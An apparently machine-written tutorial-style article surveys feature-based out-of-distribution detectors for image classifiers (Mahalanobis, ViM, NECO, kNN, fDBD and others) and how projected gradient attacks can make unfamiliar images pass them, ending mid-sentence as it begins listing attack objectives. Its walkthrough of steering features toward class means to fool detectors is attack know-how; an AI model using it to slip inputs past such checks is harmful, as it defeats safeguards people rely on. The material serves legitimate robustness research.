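# Adversarial attacks that make out-of-distribution inputs look familiar to feature-based detectors

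## How novelty detectors read the last layer

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from outside the classes or data source on which a machine-learning model was trained. An image classifier assigns any input a label from a fixed list, often with high confidence. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a crab that a classifier confidently labels "clapping". A novelty detector guards against such errors. It computes a score for each input and compares the score with a threshold, then accepts the input as in-distribution (ID) or rejects it as OOD.

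Many detectors score an input by where its representation lies in the network's last hidden layer, where a trained classifier gathers each class into a tight cluster. By making a small change to an unfamiliar image, an adversary can sometimes push its representation into one of these clusters, and the detector then accepts the image as familiar.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The first and much larger part turns an image x into a feature vector h(x), the activations of the penultimate layer. In ResNet-18, a common and fairly small image network, h(x) is a list of 512 numbers. The second part is a single linear layer. It has a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each class c, computes the logit $w_c^\top h + b_c$, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. A feature-geometry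 score is computed mainly from h(x), using distances, angles, residuals or norms.

Whatever score it uses, a detector accepts x if $s(x) \ge \tau$ and rejects it otherwise. Setting the threshold τ requires no OOD data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) choose τ so that a high fraction of ID inputs, typically 95%, passes.

Here a higher score always means a more familiar input. Sun and colleagues also use this convention, but in ViM and several later detectors, a higher score means a stranger input. The formulas below flip the sign where the original paper uses the opposite convention.

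Two numbers summarise how well a score separates in-distribution (ID) images from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Suppose a detector scores twenty ID images. Three get 3, 5 and 7, and the other seventeen get 9 or more. It also scores four OOD images, at 1, 4, 6 and 8.

- **FPR95** is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold lets through 95% of ID inputs. Accepting nineteen of the twenty ID images puts the threshold at 5. The OOD images at 6 and 8 also pass, so FPR95 is 50%.
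- **AUROC** is the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input. There are 80 possible pairs. The ID image at 3 beats one OOD image, the one at 5 beats two, the one at 7 beats three, and the other seventeen beat all four. That makes 74 wins out of 80, or 92.5%.

The same detector therefore looks good on one measure and poor on the other, which is common in this literature. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance. Below 50%, OOD images outscore ID images more often than not. If every OOD image outscored every ID image, the AUROC would be 0% and FPR95 would be 100%.

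### Neural collapse

The clusters have a surprisingly regular shape. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers across seven datasets and three families of network, and kept training them after they stopped making errors on the training set. They saved snapshots of the classifiers during training, passed the training images through each one, and recorded the features.

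Write $\mu_c$ for the class mean (the average feature vector of class c), $\mu_G$ for the global mean of all training features, and C for the number of classes. Late in training, four things happen together:

1. **NC1, variability collapse.** Each training feature contracts to its class mean, so the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$, the average of $(h-\mu_c)(h-\mu_c)^\top$, goes to zero.
2. **NC2, a symmetric spread.** The centred class means $\mu_c - \mu_G$ approach equal length and equal angles, as far apart as that symmetry allows. The cosine between any two of them tends to $-1/(C-1)$. With three classes this gives angles of 120°, with ten classes about 96°. The name for the arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
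3. **NC3, self-duality.** The weight vector of each class lines up with that class's centred mean, up to a common scale.
4. **NC4, nearest-mean classification.** The network ends up predicting whichever class has the closest mean.

When the classes are equally large, the C centred class means sum to zero, so they span only C − 1 dimensions. In a ten-class network with 512 features, fully collapsed training data therefore occupy nine dimensions and leave the other 503 empty.

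All four properties describe training inputs and may not hold for new images from the same classes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that the collapse fails on test data for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). It also reports several settings in which stronger collapse on the training set goes with worse test performance.

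Detectors rely on a weaker tendency. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) followed a ResNet-18 through training and found that unseen CIFAR-10 images stayed closer in angle to the weight vector of their predicted class than images from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. By epoch 50, long before full collapse, their detection score reached an AUROC of 94.44% on that pair, compared with 91.27% for softmax confidence.

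The four properties do not describe OOD inputs. Unfamiliar images would reasonably be expected to land outside the clusters, because training pulls familiar images into them and exerts no comparable pull on unfamiliar ones. However, the training objective does not enforce this separation. It can fail even without an attacker, when the network maps an unfamiliar image onto familiar features, a fault known as feature collapse.

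### Distance to the class means

From here on, $z$ is the centred feature $h(x) - \mu_G$ and $m_c$ is the centred class mean $\mu_c - \mu_G$. Centring shifts features and class means by the same vector, so the distances between them stay the same, but norms, angles and projections change.

The simplest score is the negative Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean:

$$s_{\text{Euc}}(x) = -\min_c \lVert z - m_c \rVert_2$$

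If ID features contract to their means and OOD features do not, the ID distances should be the smaller ones.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation against how much the training features normally vary in that direction:

$$s_{\text{Mah}}(x) = -\min_c\,(z - m_c)^\top \Sigma_W^{-1} (z - m_c)$$

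The Mahalanobis score models the features as one Gaussian per class, all sharing the covariance $\Sigma_W$. A deviation of 1 along a direction with variance 1 adds 1 to the squared distance, and the same deviation along a direction with variance 0.01 adds 100. Collapse should help because it leaves ID features so little spread within each class that an unfamiliar feature stands out even at a modest distance. Under perfect collapse, $\Sigma_W$ is zero and has no inverse, so in practice the score depends on whatever within-class variation remains. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with a shrunken version of ImageNet as the OOD set, Lee and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score separated the two datasets better than the Euclidean score.

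It does worse when the unfamiliar classes resemble the familiar ones. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, took a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and showed it CIFAR-10. The two datasets differed clearly along the 120 directions of largest variance and hardly at all along the rest, yet the rest made up a large part of the total distance and drowned the signal. Their remedy is to subtract the distance to a single background Gaussian, with covariance $\Sigma_0$, fitted to all training features regardless of class:

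$$s_{\text{Rel}}(x) = -\min_c\left[(z - m_c)^\top \Sigma_W^{-1} (z - m_c) - z^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} z\right]$$

Directions in which the classes do not differ roughly cancel, leaving those along which collapse has pulled the class means apart. The AUROC rose from about 75% to 81% on this pair and from 53% to 69% on a genomics benchmark.

How well these detectors work depends heavily on the network. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2023) lists an average AUROC of only 55.17% for the Mahalanobis score on a ResNet-50, in a comparison on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested 44 models and linked the score's inconsistent performance to large differences in feature norms, which break the Gaussian assumption. Scaling every feature vector to length 1 before measuring distances consistently improved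 the score's performance. A later large study, *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz), ties the variation to the spread and local dimension of the in-distribution features and concludes that the method is not universally reliable.

### Inside and outside the ID subspace

A second family of scores ignores which cluster a feature is near and asks whether it lies in the few dimensions that ID features use. Principal component analysis of the training features supplies those dimensions. Let P be the projection onto the leading D of them. Any centred feature then splits into a part inside the subspace, $Pz$, and a residual outside it, $z_\perp = z - Pz$, at right angles to each other:

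$$\lVert z\rVert^2 = \lVert Pz\rVert^2 + \lVert z_\perp\rVert^2$$

The plain residual score is $-\lVert z_\perp\rVert$, where $z_\perp$ is the part of an input's feature vector that lies outside the subspace occupied by training features. Neural collapse confines training features to about C − 1 dimensions, where C is the number of classes. If training hasn't moved an input's features into that subspace, they should have a larger component in the remaining dimensions.

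On its own the residual is blind to class. An input can lie in the right subspace without resembling any class in particular. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, therefore combines it with the logits $l_c$:

$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log\sum_c e^{l_c} - \alpha\lVert z_\perp\rVert$$

The first term is large when at least one class gets a large logit. The constant α, which is the average largest logit on training data divided by the average residual norm, brings the two terms to the same scale. The published version treats the scaled residual as the logit of an extra, imaginary "OOD" class and reports that class's softmax probability, which ranks inputs in the reverse order.

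NECO, which Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, derived from neural collapse, uses the share of the norm that falls inside the subspace:

$$s_{\text{NECO}}(x) = \frac{\lVert Pz\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

A feature with length 4 inside the subspace and 3 outside it has a norm of 5, a residual of 3 and a share of 4/5, or 0.8. If the inside part doubles to 8, the residual stays at 3 but the share rises to about 0.94. A change can raise the share without affecting the residual because the share is relative to the feature's norm, while the residual is an absolute length.

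The argument for NECO depends on collapse and a further hypothesis, which Ben Ammar and colleagues call NC5: as training continues, the average feature of an OOD dataset becomes orthogonal to every ID class mean, so little of that average lies in the ID subspace. They observed this trend in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (a network built on the attention mechanism of language models), both trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with CIFAR-100 and SVHN. But this evidence is about averages, and each individual OOD feature could still lie inside an ID cluster. If the features were spread evenly over all the ID clusters, they would cancel out in centred coordinates, and their average would have no component in the subspace.

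EPA, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EPA*, turns the same ratio into an angle, the principal angle between the feature and the subspace, and adds the entropy H of the softmax probabilities, which is low when the network settles on one class:

$$\theta(x) = \arccos\frac{\lVert Pz\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}, \qquad s_{\text{EPA}}(x) = -\big(\beta\,\theta(x) + H(x)\big)$$

Here β is a scaling constant computed from training data. Collapsed features lie in the subspace and far from its centre, so their angles should be small. They should also produce concentrated probabilities.

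The formulas above all measure features from the global mean, but the published versions of ViM and EPA measure them from $-(W^\top)^{+}b$, where the columns of W are the class weight vectors, b holds the biases and the plus sign denotes a pseudo-inverse. The logits become inner products with no bias term when features are measured from that origin. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their origin with the global mean, average AUROC across three ImageNet models fell from 92.71% to 90.35% and FPR95 rose from 31.87% to 39.91%.

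### Neighbours, norms and decision boundaries

Nearest-neighbour detection does without class means and Gaussians. Sun and colleagues store the features of the training images, scale each to length 1, and score a new input by the distance to its k-th closest stored feature:

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\left\lVert \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert} - u_{(k)} \right\rVert_2$$

Here $u_{(k)}$ is that k-th neighbour, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. The stored points of a collapsed class are packed closely together, so a familiar input should lie very close to its fifty nearest neighbours. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the method had an average FPR95 of 29.15%, compared with 37.94% for Mahalanobis distance. Sun and colleagues report that the scaling step, which discards the length of the feature vector, is essential to this performance.

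Other detectors score an input by the length of its feature vector, $\lVert h(x)\rVert$, or $\lVert z\rVert$ after centring. Neural collapse pushes the class means outwards into a wide symmetric frame, so the features of familiar inputs should lie farther from the centre than those of unfamiliar ones. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses the norm from whichever block of the network works best for detection. It gives a similar reason, that training forces the network to produce large activations for the images it learns from. The paper also acknowledges that unrecognisable or adversarial images can activate the same filters.

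The norm alone is an unreliable way to detect OOD inputs. When Liu and Qin used only the distance from the training mean to score inputs to an ImageNet ResNet-50, they got AUROCs between 42% and 59% on four OOD datasets, which is roughly chance.

Their own detector, fDBD, uses that distance only as a yardstick. It measures how far a feature would have to move before the network changed its prediction ŷ to some other class c, averages this over all the other classes, and divides by the distance from the mean:

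$$s_{\text{fDBD}}(x) = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq \hat y}\frac{\left|(w_{\hat y}-w_c)^\top h + (b_{\hat y}-b_c)\right|}{\lVert w_{\hat y}-w_c\rVert_2\;\lVert z\rVert_2}$$

Under neural collapse, each class mean sits in the middle of its decision region, so an input that belongs to no class should fall closer to the boundaries. Distances to the boundaries also grow as features move away from the overall mean, and dividing by the distance from that mean corrects for this. The division raised the AUROC on Texture, a set of surface patterns, from 86.79% to 92.12%, with smaller gains on the other three datasets. Liu and Qin also prove that, for collapsed ID clusters, ID features lie farther from the boundaries on average than OOD features at the same distance from the mean. The proof assumes that OOD features stay more than two standard deviations from every class mean. That may be a fair approximation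 for natural images, but attackers deliberately try to violate it.

The detector in their other paper, NCI (for Neural Collapse Inspired), takes NC1 and NC3 at their word. If training features converge to their class means and the class means line up with the weight vectors, then a centred ID feature should point along the weight vector of its predicted class. The score is the length of the weight vector's projection onto the feature, plus a norm term:

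$$s_{\text{NCI}}(x) = \frac{w_{\hat y}^\top z}{\lVert z\rVert_2} + \lambda\lVert h(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term accepts any feature within a cone around a weight vector, even if it is close to the origin. The second term, the sum of the absolute activations multiplied by a small constant λ, filters out features near the origin, where neural collapse gives no reason to expect familiar inputs.

No single score performs best in every setting. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, ranked many scores across four training datasets and several kinds of network. Scores based on class prototypes or boundaries did better where the features were more collapsed and better aligned with the weights. On fine-tuned vision transformers, residual-type scores mostly ranked highest.

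### Perturbation budgets and one step of an attack

Every score above, like the network beneath it, uses operations that have gradients almost everywhere. Anyone with access to both can therefore compute how the score changes with each pixel, which makes the scores open to attack.

An attack needs a limit, or the attacker could substitute a different image. The usual limit is a perturbation budget ε, the most that any single pixel value may change. The images within this limit form an $\ell_\infty$ ball around the original. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to move by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, about 3% of the range. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and the attacker may change all of them at once. Some work instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.

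The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it as a way to raise a classifier's loss, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark attack for testing defences. To aim it at a novelty detector, the attacker puts the familiarity score in place of the loss. One step is then

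$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x s(x^{t})\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x s$ shows whether brightening each pixel value would raise or lower the score. The attacker uses only the gradient's sign, so every value moves by the same small step η in the direction that raises the score. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then returns any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel that began at brightness 100 may range from 92 to 108. If it has reached 107 and its gradient is positive, the step takes it to 109 and the projection sets it back to 108. The attacker repeats this for tens of steps, often from several random starting points within the budget, and keeps the best result.

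Before scoring an image, Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector adds $\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x s_{\text{Mah}})$ to it, which makes the image look more familiar. The detector does this to both ID and OOD images because the step widens the gap between their scores. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, it cut FPR95 from about 45% to 8%. An attacker repeats the same step, but only on OOD images.

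Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. But they measured the classification loss of networks trained on CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits. A detector's score is a different function of the image, so a failed PGD attack on it is weaker evidence of safety until someone has checked that the score's gradients can guide the attack.

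## What counts as a successful attack on a novelty detector

An attacker can use the same gradient method to raise or lower a detector's score, starting from either a familiar or an unfamiliar image. Whether the result counts as a failure depends on how the detector should have treated the altered image, and researchers disagree about that in one common case.

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates two attacks on a detector with a system that recognises road signs. In one, the attacker slightly alters a picture of a mailbox, which belongs to none of the system's classes. The detector accepts it, the classifier labels it a stop sign, and the system takes the wrong action. In the other, the attacker alters a real stop sign until the detector rejects it, and the system fails to act on it.

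### Four kinds of attack

The mailbox example is an OOD→ID attack, and the stop sign example is an ID→OOD attack. An older kind of attack targets only the classifier, raising its loss until it mislabels a familiar image, for example by classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An evaluation can also alter both ID and OOD images in the same test.

| Attack | Starting image | What the attacker does | Correct response |
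|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | ID | Raises the classification loss | Disputed |
| ID→OOD | ID | Lowers the familiarity score below τ | Accept |
| OOD→ID | OOD | Raises the familiarity score to τ or above | Reject |
| Both sides | ID and OOD | Lowers ID scores and raises OOD scores | Accept the ID images, reject the OOD images |

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) defines the two attacks on the detector as the same optimisation with opposite signs. The attacker either minimises the score of an in-distribution image or maximises the score of an out-of-distribution image, within the perturbation budget.

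Attacking both ID and OOD images is a much harsher test than attacking only one kind. Suppose an ID image scores 10, an OOD image scores 4, the detector accepts images that score above 7, and the attacker can move any score by up to 4. Attacking the ID image lowers its score to 6, so the detector wrongly rejects it. Attacking the OOD image raises its score to 8, so the detector wrongly accepts it. Neither attack alone changes AUROC, because the ID image still outscores the OOD image (6 against 4, or 10 against 8). The order flips only when the attacker alters both images, which leaves the ID image at 6 and the OOD image at 8.

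Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, point out that attacking both ID and OOD images effectively doubles the budget. They tested a detector that used the softmax confidence of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 8/255, its AUROC fell from 97.5% on clean images to 44.8% when they attacked only the ID images, 17.2% when they attacked only the OOD images, and 0.2% when they attacked both. An "AUROC under attack" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which images the attacker altered. In deployment the two attacks don't compound, because the detector compares each input with a fixed threshold, not with other inputs.

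### Perturbations that leave membership unchanged

These definitions assume that altering an image doesn't change whether it is in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD). If the attacker turned the picture of the mailbox into a picture of a stop sign, the detector would be right to accept it. Chen and colleagues therefore define Ω(x) as the set of perturbations δ that preserve the meaning of the image, so that x and x + δ are either both ID or both OOD. They judge a detector by its worst-case performance over that set.

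Let G(x) be 1 if the detector accepts x and 0 if it rejects it, and let P and Q be the distributions of ID and OOD images. The worst-case error is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\max_{\delta\in\Omega(x)}\mathbb{1}[G(x+\delta)=0] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\max_{\delta\in\Omega(x)}\mathbb{1}[G(x+\delta)=1]\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first half is the share of ID images that some permitted perturbation causes the detector to reject. The second half is the share of OOD images that some permitted perturbation causes it to accept.

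For example, a detector that rejects 5% of clean ID images and accepts 15% of clean OOD images has an ordinary error of 10%. If permitted perturbations can raise those shares to 45% and 95%, its worst-case error is 70%. Under attack, it would then do worse than a detector that accepts every input, which always has an error of 50%.

Nobody can search all of Ω(x), so Chen and colleagues replace it with an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the set of images in which no pixel value changes by more than a small budget, 1/255 by default. They use PGD to search the ball for a bad perturbation. PGD may miss bad perturbations, so the error it finds is only a lower bound on the true worst case. The ball also leaves out many changes that preserve meaning, such as a small rotation, which can alter individual pixels by far more than the budget.

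The condition is harder to apply when a new class resembles a known one. Chen and colleagues assume that the ID and OOD distributions are "sufficiently different" and share no labels. That assumption is reasonable for mailboxes and stop signs, but less so for near-OOD data, which differ from the training data mainly in what they depict. Far-OOD data also differ in domain or style.

A classifier trained on dog breeds should treat a photograph of a wolf as out-of-distribution (OOD). Changing each pixel value by 8 brightness levels won't turn the wolf into a husky, so the perturbation meets the condition that the image stay OOD. But if people disagree about what the original photograph shows, nobody can say whether the detector should have accepted it even before the attack. Benchmarks have a cruder version of this problem. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD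 Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) notes that some OOD datasets contain objects from the in-distribution classes.

Detectors also tend to accept near-OOD images that have not been attacked. If a detector accepts 40 of 100 such images before an attack and 90 after it, the attack succeeded on 50 of the 60 images the detector originally rejected, or 83%. Counting all 90 as successes would overstate the effect of the perturbation.

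The error above averages over images drawn from Q, which suits an attacker who must use a particular image, such as one of a mailbox. If the attacker can choose any starting image and needs only one to be accepted, the membership condition still makes sense, but the average error is a poor measure of the risk. For example, if 1% of attacked OOD images get through, independently of one another, then the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Such an attacker may not even need a perturbation, because detectors already accept some unaltered OOD images.

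An attacker who doesn't need to preserve a particular image also has no reason to limit how much the image changes. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual limit by requiring the new image to lie at least a given Euclidean distance from the original (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1). The attack starts from a correctly classified CIFAR-10 image and keeps the network's label unchanged. At a distance of 16, a ResNet-18 still gave every image its original label with almost complete confidence. Five people shown such images named the right class 8% of the time and chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time.

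These images start out in-distribution and end up as colour noise. The perturbation therefore lies outside Ω(x), so Chen and colleagues' definition does not count it as an attack, even though a system that accepts the result has accepted an unfamiliar image. For unrestricted attacks, it makes more sense to judge whether the final image is in-distribution than whether the starting one was.

Borji's results also show that the correct response changes as the perturbation grows. People recognised 88% of the images at distances of 1 and 2.5, about the same as for clean images (85%). A Mahalanobis detector already rejected all of the images at a distance of 1. Under Chen and colleagues' condition, those rejections are false alarms, but rejecting the images at a distance of 16 is correct.

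A budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows a Euclidean distance of at most $(8/255)\sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.7. This is within the range where people had no trouble, which supports Azizmalayeri and colleagues' view that 8/255 does not change what an image shows. The evidence is limited because Borji collected only 12 to 23 judgements on altered images at each distance.

### Should a detector reject attacked ID images?

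Lee and colleagues wanted to use their Mahalanobis score to reject attacked ID images as well as OOD ones. They regarded both as abnormal inputs that lie far from the training distribution, "statistically or adversarially". To test this, they counted it as correct to accept clean test images and reject attacked copies.

On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 99.94% for FGSM, a single-step attack, and 95.84% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises for a small change that flips the label. When Lee and colleagues tuned the detector only on FGSM images, it reached 93.90% on Carlini–Wagner images but only 78.06% on images from DeepFool, an attack that searches for the shortest path across the decision boundary.

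In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) count the same behaviour as an error. They criticise earlier work, including that of Lee and colleagues, for raising needless alarms by treating attacked ID images as OOD. They train their own detector, SaGD, on attacked images to separate attacked ID images from OOD ones.

A detector that uses a single score will find it hard to do well on both tests. It does well on Lee and colleagues' test if it gives attacked ID images lower scores than clean ones. But if those scores fall into the range of OOD images' scores, it does badly on Li and colleagues' test.

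Chen and colleagues agree with Li and colleagues and offer some evidence. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 1/255 and passed the images to nine detectors, each at the usual 95% threshold. The detectors rejected between 4% and 13% of the attacked images. Chen and colleagues conclude that such images are closer to in-distribution data than to out-of-distribution data.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that the detectors barely responded to a tiny perturbation, but not whether they should have. A detector that should respond but can't would produce the same numbers. Detectors of the same type also respond inconsistently. The Mahalanobis detector rejected 7% of the attacked images in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but 98% of the images from an ordinary PGD attack in Borji's.

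Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use the score both to judge whether an image shows a known class and to decide whether to trust the classifier's label. If an attack makes the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the image still shows a known class, so the detector should accept it for the first purpose but reject it for the second.

The second question makes sense for a system that passes rejected inputs to a person, because checking an image usually does less harm than acting on a wrong label. But if a detector rejects every attacked image, attackers can easily make a working stop sign useless to the system. This disagreement doesn't affect OOD→ID attacks, because both sides want the detector to reject the mailbox.

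### Attacks on the classifier and attacks on the detector

Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 detectors and, like Lee and colleagues, counted attacked ID images as inputs to reject. This is slightly awkward because they also adopt Chen and colleagues' condition that a permitted perturbation does not change whether an image is ID. They add the condition that the attack must change which regions of the image the classifier relies on.

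The study uses OpenOOD, the standard benchmark suite for OOD detection, and aims every attack at the classifier alone. With a budget of 4/255, PGD caused an ImageNet ResNet-50 to misclassify images with a success rate of 99.97%. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing clean images from attacked ones on that network. In the last column, the attacker may change the pixels in a 60 by 60 patch by any amount.

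| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD on a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 52.93% | 49.18% | 89.98% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.23% | 73.33% | 65.11% | 50.99% |
| Nearest neighbour | 55.74% | 68.43% | 58.09% | 48.40% |
| ViM | 5.16% | 71.31% | 59.88% | 24.51% |
| Softmax confidence | 4.08% | 70.45% | 60.76% | 22.21% |

Under PGD, ViM gave the attacked image a higher familiarity score than the clean one in about 95% of pairs. This is probably because PGD keeps raising the classification loss after the label has flipped, which drives the wrong class's logit very high and so raises the logit term in ViM's score. Softmax confidence also scores the attacked image as more familiar, for the same reason.

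The Mahalanobis score of 99.95% is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack's objective doesn't include Mahalanobis distance. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the result to the score's use of the covariance of the features. But PGD optimizes only the classification loss, and on this network that appears to move the features far from the class means. Against DeepFool, which stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, the same detector does no better than chance. It also reached only 84.48% under PGD on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. When Borji added a small penalty on Mahalanobis distance to his attack, the detector went from catching every image to catching none.

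The study is therefore informative about attackers who don't know a detector exists. It has no direct bearing on attacks that make OOD images look in-distribution, because Lorenz and colleagues did not perturb any OOD images.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured how much the choice of target matters. They took OSAD, a defence that trains on attacked ID images and adds denoising layers to the network, and whose developers had tested it only with attacks on the classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, an attack on the classifier cut its accuracy to 41.9% but left the detection AUROC at 81.3%. An attack on the detector cut the AUROC to 54.4%, close to chance, and left classification accuracy at 77.7%. Each attack did most of its damage to its own target. (Here, unlike in Lorenz and colleagues' study, an attacked ID image still counts as ID, so the detector has to keep accepting it.)

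The 54.4% AUROC matches the figure that Azizmalayeri and colleagues report for attacking only the ID images. When they attacked both the ID and OOD images, the AUROC fell to 25.1%. Their own detector, ATD, had higher AUROCs but showed the same pattern, with 91.8% under the classifier attack, 83.7% under the detector attack and 69.3% when they attacked both sets of images.

Attacking the detector can also leave a difference that a defender could use. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) examines a score based on whether a prediction stays stable under mild changes to the image. Against ordinary PGD with a budget of 4/255, the score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 80%. When the attack also optimized for stability, the AUROC fell to 9% because the attacked images had become more stable than the clean ones. Reversing the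 score would therefore separate them with an AUROC of 91%.

Only 6% of the attacks still changed the classifier's prediction, so an attacker seldom got both a wrong label and an accepted image, although the AUROC alone suggests that the detector failed completely. The paper tested only one objective of this kind and does not claim that the score is robust, so a better-designed attack might achieve both.

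An OOD→ID attacker usually doesn't face this conflict. A mailbox belongs to none of the known classes, so any label the classifier gives it is wrong, and the attack succeeds if the detector accepts the mailbox. The attacker has a second goal only if the system must mistake the mailbox for a specific class.

### What a claim of robustness covers

Papers use "robust" to mean several of these things, and at least one that involves no attacker. Zhang and colleagues call EPA robust because it performs consistently across three networks, four OOD datasets and five levels of image corruption, such as blur. They did not test it against adversarial attacks.

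The term "adaptive" is just as ambiguous. In security research, an adaptive attack normally means one built against the specific defense being tested. Li and colleagues report results under "adaptive PGD", a standard attack from the literature that they ran for 100 and 1,000 steps, but they do not describe an attack built against SaGD's own score.

Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, distinguish more clearly between attacks on the classifier and attacks by someone who knows about the detector. Their detector combines three signals from a fixed classifier: the size of the logits, the distance to the decision boundary and the stability of the prediction when the image is flipped or cropped. Against ten attacks on the classifier, it had a higher average AUROC than 15 other detectors on each of four ImageNet networks, although the averages were only 62% to 72%. They state that it is not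 robust to an attacker who knows about the detector, and they treat that attacker as out of scope. Attacks that they built against TriScore also fooled several other detectors, including softmax confidence, without adjustment.

Lorenz and colleagues defend this kind of limit. They propose four levels of testing:

1. Use strong attacks, with settings that do not weaken them. This excludes FGSM.
2. Move beyond a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to larger models and datasets such as ImageNet.
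3. Plan for countermeasures, such as an attacker who approximates the gradients of a detector that hides them.
4. Face adaptive attacks, or attacks that turn OOD images into ID ones.

They want every new detector to go through the first level, even if its designers have other priorities. They included the fourth level for completeness from a security point of view, and do not believe that withstanding adaptive attacks is "the ultimate goal for OOD detectors".

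There is a reasonable case for this. Many detectors are meant to catch unfamiliar inputs that occur naturally, such as a new species in front of a wildlife camera, where nobody has a reason to disguise the animal. The detectors in Lorenz and colleagues' study also add little computation to an existing classifier. The adversarially robust alternatives they survey need computationally intensive training, and the evidence for them comes mostly from small datasets like CIFAR-10.

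From a security perspective, an attacker who wants an input accepted will target whatever is rejecting it. Tests that attack only the classifier leave out this attacker, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that they give a false sense of robustness. Keeping the detector's parameters secret may not help much. Borji fitted a second Mahalanobis detector on separate data and did not use it to build the attack, but the images that evaded the first detector also evaded the second.

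## Moving to a class mean, shrinking the residual, raising the norm

To make a detector accept an unfamiliar image, an attacker must choose a direction in which to push the feature vector and find a pixel change that pushes it that way. The direction depends on which score the detector uses, but the attacker can always compute the pixel change with the chain rule.

### From the features back to the pixels

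Suppose a score depends on the image only through its feature vector, so that $s(x) = S(h(x))$. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of rates at which each feature changes with each pixel value. For a ResNet-18 and a 32 by 32 colour image, it has 512 rows and 3,072 columns. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x s(x) = J(x)^\top g, \qquad g = \nabla_h S(h(x))$$

The vector g has 512 entries and points in the feature-space direction that raises the score fastest. Multiplying it by $J^\top$ gives a vector with 3,072 entries, one for each pixel value. Software computes this product in one backward pass through the network, without writing out the Jacobian.

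A PGD step of size η raises the score by about $\eta\lVert J^\top g\rVert_1$, which is η times the sum of the absolute pixel gradients. If each of the 3,072 pixel values affects the score by 0.01 per brightness level, changing them all by one level raises the score by about 31.

The features don't move exactly along g, because the network stretches some directions and squeezes others. The Jacobian also changes with the image, so the attacker recomputes the gradient after every step. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) tried to move one image's features to those of another using only the Jacobian at the starting image, and the distance never fell below about 80% of the original. When they optimised through the full network, with a budget of 10 brightness levels, the remaining distance averaged 12% of the original.

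### Three objectives

The most direct objective is to move the feature to a chosen class mean $m_c$. The attacker maximises

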